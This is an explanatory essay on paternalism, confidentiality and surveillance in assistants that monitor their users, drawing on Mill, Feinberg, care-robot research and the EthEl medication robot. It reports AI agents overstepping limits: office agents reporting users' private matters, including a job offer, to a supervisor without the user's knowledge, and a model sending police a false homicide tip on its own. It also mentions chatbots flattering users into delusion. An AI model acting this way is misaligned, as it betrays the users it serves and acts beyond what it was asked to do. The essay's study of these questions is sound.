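# Paternalism and surveillance in agents that monitor the people they assist

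## How an assistant comes to report on its user

Many of the devices and programs that help people also observe them. A pillbox with a sensor in its lid reminds its owner to take a tablet and records whether the lid opened. Fall detectors, care robots, chatbots and AI agents that sort an employee's email also need information about a person in order to help, and once they have it they can pass it on. Here, an assistant is any device, robot or AI agent that carries out tasks for a person, its user, and can observe that person while doing so. Doctors, lawyers and philosophers were arguing about when a helper may overrule or expose someone long before such machines existed, mostly under the headings of paternalism (interfering with people for their own good) and confidentiality.

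Three cases show how much the situations can differ. In the first, a 74-year-old with heart failure skips a morning diuretic, which increases urination, before a long journey on a bus with no toilet. The user understands the illness and the drug well, and the pillbox signals a missed dose. Travel is a common reason for missing medicine. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial Studying the Effect of Medication Adherence Tools*, 42 of 200 heart-failure patients gave it as the cause, second only to poor memory, though the count does not separate people who left their tablets at home from people who chose not to take them.

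In the second case, an adult tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts.

In the third, an employee asks a work assistant to go through some files and list outstanding tasks, and the assistant finds a job offer from another company. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (Jeong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) staged a very similar case with Claude Cowork, an office agent made by Anthropic. The researchers set up the agent as if a PhD student's supervisor had supplied it and controlled its settings. The student asked for a summary of what needed doing, and a hidden instruction directed the agent to forward the summary to the supervisor. The agent included an offer letter from a start-up, as part of a note on "career growth opportunities". The researchers ran this on their own messaging system and knew of no real case, but they needed only a few revisions of the agent's instructions to get this result.

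### Sensing, inferring, deciding, telling

An assistant's help turns into reporting through the same four steps each time. The assistant senses something, infers what it means, decides whether it matters, and tells a recipient, meaning whoever learns what it observed. Engineers have long divided automation in much the same way. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the work machines can take over into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. They offered the split as a guide to what to automate and how far.

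Monitoring can go wrong at different steps in different cases. *The impact of digital adherence technologies on treatment outcomes* (Mohamed, Zary and colleagues, 2025) describes a digital pillbox that records when someone opens the container. An assistant can only infer from this that the user swallowed a tablet. A sensor attached to the pill itself, which signals to a patch on the user's body, leaves much less to infer, but it extends the monitoring inside the body. In the diuretic case, the lid stayed shut and the user took nothing, so both the record and the inference are correct. The problem comes at the third step, deciding whether the missed dose matters. That depends on how ill the person is, why they skipped it and whether they mean to take it that evening, none of which a sensor in a lid can register.

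Sensing is trivial for the chatbot because the user typed the words, and nearly all the difficulty is in working out what they mean. In the job offer case, the letter is easy to find and understand, but whether it matters depends entirely on who wants to know.

One party need not take all four steps. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how software scans ChatGPT for signs of trouble and flags some accounts and conversations, which trained staff then read in context. The most worrying cases go to a deeper investigation against structured criteria. People decide whether the company notifies the police, which it does when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

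An AI agent with access to email or the web can carry out the whole sequence alone. In July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and the model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip did not concern a user, but it shows that an agent can send a report without going through a person.

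### Who is involved, and who starts the report

Besides the user and the recipient, there are usually two other parties. The deployer is the organisation that supplies or configures the assistant, such as a clinic, an insurer or an employer. The developer builds the underlying AI model. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, generally gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to "operators" (roughly, deployers), then to users. Operators may restrict what Claude does for users, but they may not direct it against users' basic interests. Whatever an operator's instructions, Claude should by default never facilitate unauthorised data collection or privacy violations against users.

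One organisation often fills two roles. OpenAI is both developer and deployer of ChatGPT. An employer that installs a work assistant may be both deployer and recipient, which is more worrying because the same party writes the instructions and reads the reports.

Reports also differ in who initiates them. The company running the service may do it under its own existing policy, as OpenAI does when it calls the police. A deployer may write the reporting into the assistant's instructions, as the imaginary supervisor did. The model may also do it unprompted, in the middle of another task. Jeong and colleagues tested ten leading models as office agents and found that six reported users' behaviour to someone else without explicit instruction. These cases differ in who can answer for the report, though they may all feel the same to the user because somebody now knows. If a company wrongly calls the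 police, critics can read its policy and question the reviewer's judgement. When a model reports unprompted, the cause is a disposition left over from training, which the deployer may not know about and which may change with the next version.

### What counts as paternalism

People who object to an assistant that reports on its user often call it paternalistic. In *Paternalism*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin defines an act as paternalistic when it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, is done without their consent, and is done only because the person acting believes it will improve their welfare or promote their interests, values or good.

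Dworkin thinks the first condition is the trickiest. He gives the example of a wife who hides her sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal. It is unclear whether she has limited his liberty. A report is even harder to classify, because a nurse who learns that the 74-year-old skipped a tablet has not stopped anyone from doing anything. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a wider definition, which covers interference with a person's decision-making as well as limits on their liberty. Under that definition, a report meets the condition if it leads to a phone call that reopens the decision, or if the user takes the tablet only to avoid the call. A report that the recipient files without acting on it looks more like a breach of privacy, which is a separate complaint. So it is hard to say whether a disclosure was paternalistic without knowing what the recipient did next.

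The second condition is simpler. People who do not know that an assistant is reporting on them have not consented to it, so secrecy does not excuse the assistant.

Paternalism also comes in degrees. John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge when nobody can warn him in a language he understands. A soft paternalist would hold him back just long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him go if he knows and still wants to cross. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even then. In the diuretic case, soft paternalism justifies about one question, which is whether the user realises that today's tablet is still in the box. Once the user says yes and explains about the bus, it justifies nothing further. It justifies far more in the suicidal case, because depression may be driving the wish and finding out takes longer than a single question.

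Dworkin also distinguishes mistakes about means from mistakes about ends. Weak paternalism, in his terms, corrects only mistakes about means, such as a user's false belief that skipping the drug is harmless. Overruling a user who knows the risk but cares more about a bearable journey is strong paternalism.

Reporting systems tend to blur the distinction between autonomy and independence. Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, define autonomy as choosing for oneself and acting on the choice, and independence as being able to act on it without needing other people's permission, help or money. In their example, a man chooses a sailor's life but needs a shipping company to hire him, so the choice is fully his own but he depends on an employer to carry it out. Promoters of home monitoring usually say that it preserves independence, and a sensor that alerts a clinic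 may well keep someone out of a care home for longer. But it can also move decisions from the user to the clinic. The user then has more independence and less autonomy, and a brochure that mentions only independence omits the loss of autonomy.

The other distinction is between decision-making capacity and good judgement. Capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires everyone to presume that a person has capacity until someone establishes otherwise, and bars them from treating a person as incapable "merely because he makes an unwise decision". According to the government's explanatory notes, a person with capacity has the right to make irrational or eccentric decisions. The Act's duties to act in a person's best interests and to consider the least restrictive option apply to people who lack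 capacity. So even an assistant that reliably detects bad choices is not detecting incapacity. If the 74-year-old skipped the diuretic every day for a month, the pillbox's log alone would not show that the user was unable to decide.

### Whose interest the report serves

Under Dworkin's third condition, an act is paternalistic only if it is done for the person's own good. A report on a user may serve the interests of the user, another person, or the deployer, and only one made for the user's sake can be paternalistic. A warning that a user plans to attack someone is for the victim's sake, so it should be judged by how likely and how serious the attack is.

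Reports to employers and insurers mostly serve the deployer. An employer who learns that a user has another job offer can start looking for a replacement or hold back a promotion. An insurer that learns of missed doses can use them in setting a premium. "Paternalism" is usually the wrong word for this, and too kind a one, because neither is acting for the user's own good. A paternalist has to point to some benefit for the user, and can be shown to be mistaken about it. A deployer acting for itself must justify the report some other way, usually by the user's agreement, which raises the question of how free the user was to refuse.

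Sorell and Draper ask of any care technology "whom it assists", and they use much the same reasoning to defend home monitoring against comparisons with Big Brother. State surveillance gathers evidence for the benefit of the public or the state, whereas home monitoring is meant to help the person it monitors, is installed with that person's consent, and leads to a rescue rather than an arrest. The defence is fair, but only while those facts hold. If the same sensor feeds an insurer's pricing model, the defence no longer applies, even though nothing in the user's home has changed.

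Motives are often mixed. An insurer that pays for a pillbox wants fewer hospital bills, and the user also wants to stay out of hospital. Dworkin wonders whether "only" is too strong for his third condition. A rough test is whether the deployer would still want the report if the user gained nothing from it. If so, the user's benefit is a side effect. The stated purpose is weak evidence either way, as the phrase about career growth shows.

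OpenAI roughly follows this division. Its reports go to the police when the danger is to other people, and to someone close to the user when the danger is to the user. *Helping people when they need it most*, an earlier OpenAI statement, said the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. By April 2026 the company could notify parents who had linked their account to a teenager's, and it had announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact in advance.

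### From informing to acting

Telling someone else is only one way an assistant can respond to a worrying observation. The options can be roughly ordered from least to most intrusive. Several of the examples below come from Sorell and Draper.

| Rung | What the assistant does | Example in the home |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Gives the user a fact | A sensor alerts the user that the bath is overflowing |
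| Remind | Prompts the user about something due | A pillbox beeps at the hour of a dose |
| Persuade | Urges a course of action | A robot coaxes a stroke patient to repeat an exercise |
| Refuse | Declines to help with what the user has chosen | A robot will not lift the user over a balcony rail |
| Notify | Tells a recipient | A robot reports a fall to a carer who lives elsewhere |
| Act | Changes the situation directly | A smart home shuts off the water |

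Informing and reminding leave every option open. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, counts reminders and warnings as "nudges", influences that forbid nothing and barely change incentives, so they hardly count as interference. Persuasion is acceptable as long as it is honest; Anthropic rules out creating false urgency and exploiting emotions. Refusal is the first step at which the user fails to get what they chose. How much that matters depends on the alternatives. If a robot declines to fetch a cigarette, a user who can walk to the kitchen can still get it, but a user who cannot stand has to go without.

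The order is only approximate, because the ladder ranks two different losses on one scale. Users lose control when the assistant overrides them by refusing or acting, and they lose privacy when it notifies someone else. Many people would rather have a machine turn off a tap than call a relative, and the order reverses in this way in Sorell and Draper's flood example. A system that cuts off the water and then asks the user what to do next leaves the user in charge, while one that asks an outsider instead does not, unless the user is incapacitated.

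For the skipped diuretic, the bottom two rungs, reminding and urging, are easy to try and may be enough. For the suicidal user, OpenAI starts by offering crisis lines and encouraging the user to contact a professional or someone they trust. It also trains the model not to facilitate self-harm. The job offer does not fit the ladder, because the employee knows about the letter and has not asked for help with it, so the assistant has nothing to remind them of or urge them to do. An assistant that reports the offer goes straight to "notify" without having had anything to tell the user first, which is a fair sign that the report was never for the user's benefit.

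## The view that the assistant should answer to the user alone

The simplest rule is that an assistant works only for the user. It can point out that the user hasn't taken today's pill and try to persuade them to take it. It may not block a competent adult's choices about their own life, and it needs the user's consent to tell anyone what it has observed. People who hold this view usually make an exception for danger to others, which needs a separate argument.

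### Mill and Feinberg on self-regarding choices

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that society may use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. A person's own good, physical or moral, "is not a sufficient warrant". It justifies reasoning with people, persuading them or even begging them, but not forcing them or making them suffer if they refuse. An assistant that follows Mill can therefore inform, remind and persuade the user freely.

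Mill's principle applies equally to legal penalties and to "the moral coercion of public opinion", so it can cover notifying someone, even though that looks milder than force. Mill had society at large in mind, but a family's disapproval can work the same way. If the pillbox alerts a daughter and the 74-year-old takes the next tablet only to avoid an argument with her, the daughter now has a say in a decision that was not hers.

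Mill gave two main reasons for leaving people alone. Ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than any outsider, so outsiders who interfere usually get it wrong. People also improve their judgement by using it, which requires the freedom to make foolish choices. Both are claims about what usually happens, and monitoring weakens the first. A device that tracks weight and blood pressure may reveal things about a user's heart that the user has not noticed, though it does not record the user's everyday circumstances.

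The American philosopher Joel Feinberg wanted a defence of personal autonomy that did not depend on who knows best. *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy* (Feinberg, 1983) compares a person to a sovereign state. One foreign fishing boat in a country's waters infringes its sovereignty, as does a squadron of fighter jets over its capital. The jets are more serious, but the boat's owner cannot excuse the trespass by showing that it was minor and convenient. For Feinberg, a person's territory includes their body, property, privacy and at least the major decisions of their life. It also includes choosing which personal information to disclose, so reporting on a person against their wishes is a trespass, just as overriding their decisions is.

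Feinberg described four ways a person's right to choose might relate to that person's good. The right might matter only because choosing for oneself tends to work out well. Interference might always do more harm than it prevents; Mill would have welcomed this view, but Feinberg thought Mill could not prove it. The right and the good might have equal standing and have to be weighed case by case. Or the right might come first, even when the person chooses badly. Feinberg preferred this last view, the only one of the four that rules out in principle weighing welfare against the right to choose.

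The argument for this view relies on imagining yourself as the person overruled. You would be glad to learn that you had a fact wrong, but if you had the facts right and thought the risk worth taking, you would not want someone else's values to replace your own. Even people who come to regret a choice may not wish that someone had forcibly stopped them. This argument fits the diuretic case almost perfectly.

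Feinberg's protection of choices does not settle the case of a suicidal user, because it covers only voluntary ones. According to *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, he accepted that the law may prevent people from harming themselves when their choice is not substantially voluntary.

The other difficulty is deciding where a person's sovereignty ends. Feinberg admitted that its limits are obscure, and started from Mill's distinction between decisions that mainly affect the person making them and decisions that directly affect others. A bachelor who drinks himself into a stupor alone every evening, but turns up fit for work every morning, mainly affects himself. His colleagues may be sad about it, but that effect is too indirect to give them a say. Feinberg also considered people who find it absurd to defend someone's sovereignty over a seat belt. He thought they should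 limit sovereignty to life's critical decisions rather than call small violations of it acceptable. Users of assistants would lose a great deal of protection under that narrower limit, because decisions about tablets, baths and walking frames are mostly small matters.

### Sorell and Draper's order of values

Sorell and Draper reached a similar position by asking how people ordinarily treat adults. They wrote for ACCOMPANY, an EU-funded project that adapted the Care-O-bot, a mobile robot, as a companion for frail older people living alone. They wanted the robot's design to promote six values: autonomy, independence, enablement (having the means to carry out one's choices), safety, privacy and social connectedness. They argued that autonomy should normally take priority when these values conflict.

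They first argue that an older person is an adult like any other. Many younger people are forgetful or slow on their feet, and nobody concludes that they cannot run their own lives. A middle-aged man may rely on his daughter for meals and laundry, but she does not get to decide whom he sees. Anyone who wants to treat an older adult differently has to show that age has made that person less able to make decisions, and frailty alone does not show this.

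Sorell and Draper think that if older people keep the right to decide, that right may extend to deciding what counts as an emergency. In some telecare schemes, which monitor people at home from a distance, the monitoring staff decide this. A competent person could decide instead, using a wearable alarm. Someone who has fallen but expects to get up again has had a mishap rather than an emergency, and strangers need not come to help. Similarly, a sensor that detects a missed dose of medicine should alert the user, who is then free to take it or not, and no remote carer needs to know.

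Sorell and Draper argue that older users should be able to switch off a robot's prompts to use a walking frame. An older person may prefer a week of bruises to using the frame or staying in a chair, and younger adults make that sort of choice all the time. To the objection that safety should rank above autonomy because nobody can choose anything after a fatal accident, Sorell and Draper reply that most accidents are not fatal. They accept that a fall which is minor at 45 may be serious at 90, but they still want a high threshold for stepping in, because a cautious enough safety regime would leave the user with nothing to decide.

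Supporters of this view also argue that privacy has a practical use. People learn what they can still manage partly by trying things when nobody is watching, and they can then plan around what they find. A robot that reports every failed attempt removes this chance to learn in private. Surveys of telecare users also find that they dislike losing control over when other people find out that they are getting frailer.

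None of this is an objection to monitoring itself. Sorell and Draper's answer to the Big Brother comparison rests on the purpose of home monitoring and the user's consent to it. In *Ethical Dimensions of Human-Robot Interactions in the Care of Older People*, Draper, Sorell and colleagues (2014) later conceded that this answer "only goes some way" towards allaying the fears they had heard from potential users. This is not surprising, because purpose and consent describe the arrangement when it starts, and a user cannot learn from them who is looking at the records on a particular afternoon.

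Sorell and Draper make an exception to user control when a user asks a robot to lift them over a balcony rail. They think the robot should refuse even if the request is competent and fully autonomous, because a robot would not normally be able to tell such a request from one that came from treatable depression.

This concession supports only the robot's refusal, not telling anyone else about it. But the reason for it, that the robot cannot tell whether the user is competent, applies equally to a pillbox whose user skips a diuretic. The two cases must differ in how serious a mistake would be, since a skipped tablet leaves time to ask again and a fall from a balcony does not. If the seriousness of a mistake helps decide what the assistant should do, though, the assistant is again taking the user's welfare into account.

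Sorell and Draper largely accept this. They allow that threats to life or physical well-being can outweigh autonomy, and that a robot should sometimes report a fall against the user's wishes. They would even let a robot refuse to do things that users could reasonably do for themselves, perhaps under terms that the user agreed to when the robot arrived. In Feinberg's terms, they hold the balancing view, weighted heavily towards autonomy, rather than the sovereignty view.

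### What older people thought

ACCOMPANY then took these conflicts to the people who might live with such a robot. Draper and Sorell (2016), in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, reported on 21 focus groups with 123 participants in France, the Netherlands and the UK. Nine groups consisted of older people, 55 in all, aged between 62 and 95. The rest brought together 30 informal carers, such as relatives, and 38 paid ones. Every group discussed four invented stories:

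| Person | The conflict |
|---|---|
| Marie, 78 | She has leg ulcers and should move around more. She tells her nurse that she does, but the robot's records could show otherwise. |
| Frank, 89 | He has one friend to talk to about fishing. His daughter wants the robot to steer him towards an online forum. |
| Nina, 70 | She has been rude to her daughter and carers since a stroke. The robot withholds help until she asks politely. |
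| Louis, 75 | He falls about once a week and does not want his family alerted. They want alerts, and they want to block his online poker. |

Participants mostly looked for compromises, such as letting Marie schedule her walks around her favourite television programme. When none was available, the older people tended to think that the householder's wishes should prevail. Informal carers relied on persuasion and accepted that they might have to give in. Paid carers were less willing to give in, and one imagined telling Louis that he must accept the alerts, "else we can't support you staying at home any more".

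Many participants approved of methods that Mill might not have counted as persuasion. One suggested bringing up the fishing forum on Frank's screen and pretending it was an accident. Participants were warier of pressure from the robot itself, which never gets tired and could wear a person down until they complied.

The groups departed from the user-only view on falls, where the predominant feeling in every group was that the robot should call for help whatever the user had said. Louis had once lain on the floor for several hours and developed a bladder infection, and his daughters-in-law had taken turns looking after him. Participants would usually give him time to get up first, and one Dutch carer suggested ten minutes in the same spot, but they never agreed on exactly when the alarm should sound. They would let him choose whom the robot called, as long as it called someone.

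The older people largely shared this discomfort, so carers' anxiety does not fully explain it. In *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding*, Draper, Sorell and colleagues examined the older people's groups separately. These participants sympathised with Louis's wish to try standing up by himself, but they were uncomfortable with letting him program the robot never to summon help.

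Older participants raised few objections to clinicians seeing the robot's health data but were more divided about relatives seeing it. Some objected to using the data to catch people out, and one called the monitoring of Marie "very Big Brother-ish". Draper and Sorell agreed with that objection and concluded that clinicians should not use the robot to check what patients say about following their treatment unless the patients consent. Patients with a robot would then be as free to mislead the nurse as patients without one. But Draper and Sorell also thought that an alarm might be justified if missed medicine became dangerous, and that safety might matter more than they had first supposed.

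The researchers wrote the stories to bring out conflicts between values they had already chosen, and they say this almost certainly biased the responses. They did not try to count opinions or generalise from them. Participants were also mostly judging somebody else, whereas Feinberg's argument depends on imagining that you are the one overruled. A person who wants the alarm on for Louis might still switch it off in their own home. Even so, the groups give little support to the idea that older people want an assistant that always answers to them. They seem to want one that answers to them unless they have fallen and cannot get up.

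### The argument from loyalty

Another argument for the user-only view starts from how much an assistant can access. *AI Snitches*, an open letter from the digital rights group Fight for the Future to six large technology companies, gives the example of booking a holiday rental with friends, for which an AI agent may need the user's messages, calendar, card details and passwords. The letter demands that whatever a user gives an agent should be "for the user alone", beyond the reach of even a subpoena. This is a campaign demand, and it needs an explanation of why the companies would owe users so much.

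Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers of AI assistants meet the usual conditions for being fiduciaries. A fiduciary must act in another person's interest, as a trustee must for a beneficiary. The conditions are that one party has discretion over matters central to another's welfare, and that the other party cannot adequately protect themselves. Developers control how the assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it steps in. Users cannot inspect any of this, and they rely on the assistant more heavily the longer they use it and the more they tell it.

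Lange thinks a fiduciary relationship depends on an undertaking to act in the user's interest. Discretion over someone is not enough, since employers have discretion over their employees without being fiduciaries. A developer makes such an undertaking by designing an assistant that seems attentive and concerned, which invites people to rely on it. A disclaimer in the small print does not necessarily cancel that undertaking. The resulting duties fall on the developer, or on whoever else controls the relevant feature, and not on the assistant.

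On this view, developers owe users four duties. Loyalty forbids them to put their own interests, or a third party's, ahead of the user's. Care requires competent and informed judgement. Good faith limits what they may use their control for, and candour requires them to tell users what they need to know to protect themselves.

The duty of loyalty is strict, meaning that it can be breached without causing harm. A trustee who puts trust money into a business she personally profits from has done wrong even if the investment succeeds. Lange applies this to developers who tune assistants to keep people engaged, but it also applies to reporting. A developer that secretly sold missed-dose records to an insurer would be in breach even if no user's premium rose.

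Lange's discussion of good faith comes closest to Feinberg. Lange imagines a developer that makes its assistant push back more often because it believes this is better for users. The developer expects to lose business, and it announces the change and its reasons in advance. Lange thinks this still breaches good faith, even if the developer is right about what is good for people, because users never agreed to the developer's idea of how they should live. The objection does not apply to changes that the law requires or that protect children and third parties.

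However, the duty of good faith protects users better against later changes to the terms they accepted than against bad original terms. It applies from the moment a person starts using the assistant, and leaves developers wide latitude over the initial design. A pillbox that openly reports missed doses from the day it arrives does not breach this duty, although the other three duties still apply.

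The duty of care requires developers to watch their users. Some harms build up too slowly for a user to notice. Someone vulnerable to delusions may lose touch with reality over weeks of conversation with a chatbot that keeps agreeing, and an isolated person may come to depend on it and neglect human relationships. The pattern may be invisible in any single exchange but clear in data from many users. Lange argues that a developer that could look for such patterns and does not is in breach, whether or not it could have prevented the harm.

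This is hard to reconcile with the demand that only the user should have access to the data. Lange accepts that privacy can legitimately limit what a developer monitors, but not that a developer may choose a private design to avoid finding out. He also acknowledges that the obligation to know is a form of power over the user. As remedies, he proposes written procedures for intervening and independent review of the developer's decisions. The fiduciary argument therefore gives users a strong claim to the developer's loyalty, but not a right to go unobserved.

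Its reach is also uncertain. Critics of similar proposals for digital platforms doubt that anyone could enforce such duties at that scale, and worry that the fiduciary label would displace stronger regulation. Lange limits his argument to people who use an assistant voluntarily, and leaves open whether it extends to employment and dependency. It therefore does not yet cover the employee with the job offer, or many people who depend on others for care.

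### Isolation, decline and harms the user cannot see

A user who controls everything the assistant shares may end up with nobody to share it with. Sorell and Draper acknowledge that people often manage their own affairs because they are alone, and that technology sometimes replaces visits from carers. They reply that company is good for people when they choose it, and that unchosen company can simply empower busybodies. Video calls can connect users with the friends and relatives they want to see. Some focus group participants similarly described acquaintances who had kept to themselves all their lives and were not lonely.

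This is a good answer for Frank. If he is lonely, someone should offer him company, which reporting on him would not provide. It is a poor answer for Louis after a bad fall. When a person who lives alone turns off his alarm, he can no longer count on someone noticing that he has not got up, as he could if he lived with others.

Gradual cognitive decline is harder to deal with. Sorell and Draper confine their argument to people with decision-making capacity, but ACCOMPANY intended its robot for people whose memory was starting to decline, and a robot might stay in the home for years. Feinberg's theory also has trouble here, because it treats the capacity to govern oneself as a matter of degree but the authority to do so as absolute. A person in slow decline must therefore lose that authority at some point, and no particular point will look like the right one. Focus group participants were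 more flexible, and thought that failing mental abilities could be a reason to give a person's choices less weight, especially when those choices were risky or needed the help of a reluctant carer.

Defenders of user authority can reply that forgetfulness is not incapacity, and that a person who can no longer manage money may still be able to make decisions about medication. Both points are true, but they do not explain how anyone would find out if the user lost that ability too. The assistant may hold the best evidence, such as months of repeated questions and double doses. If it answers to the user alone, it can show that evidence only to the person who is becoming less able to judge it. The most promising solution is to show the user the evidence early, while they can still choose someone to tell. But this relies on the user's earlier agreement, which may conflict with what they want later.

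The last objection concerns harms that users cannot see, including the slow drift into delusion that Lange describes. The natural reply is for the assistant to tell the user. Feinberg assumes that people who have a fact wrong want to know, and the assistant can tell them without involving anyone else. This is usually enough for a drug interaction or a forgotten dose.

This view works less well when the harm affects the user's judgement. Lange notes that warning people at sign-up about a flattering assistant predictably fails, because they forget the warning or assume it does not apply to the present conversation. Someone with a growing delusion may not believe a warning at all. Their choices may then no longer be substantially voluntary, and even Feinberg would allow someone to step in. But the developer has to judge whether the user has lost the ability to see what is happening or merely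 wants something the developer thinks unwise. Lange concedes this, and would open the judgement to independent review, free from commercial interest. Without that review, a company could set aside a user's authority by declaring the user unable to exercise it.

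## The view that the user's welfare can justify overriding or telling someone

The user-only view is weakest when something has damaged the user's judgement. On a rival view, an assistant may override its user, or tell someone what it has observed, when this is likely enough to spare the user serious harm. People who hold this view usually agree that autonomy matters a great deal, but they don't think it always outweighs the user's welfare.

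### Choosing against one's own aims

People may understand their own lives better than outsiders do, as Mill thought, but they still make predictable mistakes. They give too much weight to the present, underestimate their own risks, and stay with whatever option takes no effort. The economist Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, in *Nudge* (2008), concluded that whoever arranges a choice should try to leave people better off "as judged by themselves". Their best-known example is the workplace pension. Many employees never get round to joining if they have to sign up, and far more save if the employer enrols them automatically and lets them leave.

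A pillbox could follow this advice by turning on an evening reminder by default. It could also send alerts to a nurse unless the user turned them off, which is more troubling, though it sounds just as gentle. Automatic enrolment works because people rarely change a default, so many users would share their records without deciding to.

The American philosopher Sarah Conly thinks nudges are too weak, because some people will opt out of a helpful default for bad reasons, and they may be the ones who most need help. She also thinks nudges are manipulative, since they exploit the biases they are meant to correct. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), she defends laws that remove the bad option, such as a ban on cigarettes. She argues that these laws correct people's means of reaching their own goals, and she doubts that letting people wreck their own plans is a way of respecting them. Most smokers want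 to be healthy and live a long time, and smoking defeats those aims, so a ban helps them get what they already want.

She does set conditions. The ban must prevent something that really conflicts with people's long-term aims, it must work, its benefits must outweigh its drawbacks, and there must be no more efficient measure available. Overriding the 74-year-old who skips a diuretic before a bus journey fails the first condition. This user wants both a working heart and a bearable journey, and is giving up a little of the first for a lot of the second. Skipping the tablet every day for a month might be different if the user also says they want to stay out of hospital. Someone who forgets a tablet is more clearly failing to do what they want, but a reminder deals with that without overriding anyone.

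Conly's argument is also about laws, and it is somewhat weaker when applied to assistants. A ban on selling cigarettes rests on evidence about millions of smokers, and nobody has to watch them to enforce it. An assistant has to judge one person's choice, using information it got by watching that person. It can expect some mistakes because people often choose badly, but it can't tell from that which choices are mistaken.

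### What silence can cost

Sophie Rottenberg was a 29-year-old American who left her job as a public health policy analyst in 2024 and spent the summer travelling. That autumn she told her parents that she was anxious and sleeping badly, which they put down to job hunting. By Thanksgiving she was using the word depression. She died by suicide in early February 2025.

Her parents, her best friend and her therapist did not know that she was suicidal, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). She had confided in ChatGPT over several months and nearly 1,800 pages, while it played a therapist called Harry. Her parents found out months after her death, when her friend asked to look at her laptop.

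ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line, though it is unclear whether she contacted it. On the user-only view, it seems the chatbot could only have recommended help again, more persuasively. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to be connected to a person trained to assess the risk and get them into care. A recommendation leaves the user to make that connection, and they may be in no state to do so.

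The case for telling someone is unusually strong here because Rottenberg already had a therapist, who was an obvious person to tell. The therapist had a professional duty of confidentiality and did not know the most important fact about Rottenberg. Telling the therapist would have been a much smaller disclosure than telling the police or even her parents. Feinberg might also have accepted it, since he allowed interference with choices that are not substantially voluntary.

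Nobody can know whether telling someone would have saved her. The therapist might not have been able to prevent her death, and she might never have written those messages if she had expected anyone else to read them. But her mother, Laura Reiley, believes that the chatbot kept her from opening up to other people. If she is right, the chatbot's silence was not neutral, because her daughter was telling it things she might otherwise have told someone who could act on them. The psychologist Vaile Wright told NPR that people who feel they are a burden to others may turn to a chatbot because it is free, always available and doesn't judge them.

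OpenAI estimated in autumn 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in their conversations in a given week. With 900 million users, that is about 1.35 million people a week. A policy of telling someone would therefore affect many people who are not about to die, and it needs a way to weigh what they would lose.

### How EthEl weighs a refusal

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, have built systems that do this weighing explicitly. Their best-known design is EthEl, short for "ethical eldercare robot", which reminds people to take medicine and decides when to tell an overseer, usually a doctor or nurse, that they haven't taken it.

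EthEl grew out of a program that advised health-care workers. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, considered a competent adult who refuses a recommended treatment. Should the health-care worker accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind? They drew on an idea from the British philosopher W. D. Ross, that people have several duties, each of which can give way to a stronger one. Three duties mattered in this dilemma, and each possible action got a score for each duty:

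| Score | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | Likely to prevent severe harm | Likely to improve quality of life significantly | Follows the patient's wishes and believes the decision is fully autonomous |
| +1 | Likely to prevent some harm | Likely to improve it somewhat | Follows the patient's wishes but doubts that the decision is fully autonomous |
| 0 | Not likely to cause or prevent harm | Neither action is likely to improve it | Not used |
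| −1 | Likely to cause some preventable harm | The other action would have improved it somewhat | Tries again to change the patient's mind |
| −2 | Likely to cause severe preventable harm | The other action would have improved it significantly | Not used, because nobody forces treatment on the patient |

A decision counts as fully autonomous only if the patient understands the situation and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of internal constraints such as pain, drug effects or irrational fears.

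Ross left the choice between conflicting duties to intuition. Anderson and colleagues wanted a program to learn from examples how to make that choice. In one example, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, and will probably die without it. Accepting the refusal scores −2 for avoiding harm but +2 for autonomy, and the right answer is to accept it. The researchers took their answers from the work of two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from their project's ethicist.

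The program learned from four of the 18 possible cases, plus four wrong answers made by swapping the two actions in each. It started with a principle that ranked every action above every other, then tightened the principle until it accepted all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. The final principle also gave the accepted answer in the other 14 cases. Under this principle, the health-care worker should challenge a refusal only if the patient's decision was not fully autonomous and accepting it would lead either to any harm or to a severe loss of benefit.

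The scoring protects patients whose refusal is fully autonomous. Trying again always scores −1 for autonomy, while accepting such a refusal scores +2, and no amount of harm can outweigh that three-point gap. If there is some doubt about the patient's autonomy, accepting scores +1, which leaves a two-point gap that harm can outweigh.

EthEl applied the same reasoning to medicine, with notifying the overseer in place of trying again. Anderson and Anderson (2010), in *Robot Be Good*, describe how they put it into Nao, a small humanoid robot that could find a patient, bring the medicine, talk to them and email the overseer. The overseer first enters five things:

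- the time the dose is due
- the most harm that missing it could do
- how many hours that harm would take to develop
- the most good the dose could do
- how many hours it would take to lose that good

The robot uses these entries to update the scores over time. When a dose has only just come due, a delay does little harm, so respect for autonomy favours leaving the patient alone. The longer the patient waits, the worse it becomes not to remind them, and later not to notify anyone. The robot reminds the patient once its principle favours doing so. It emails the overseer only if the patient has not complied and could be harmed or lose considerable benefit.

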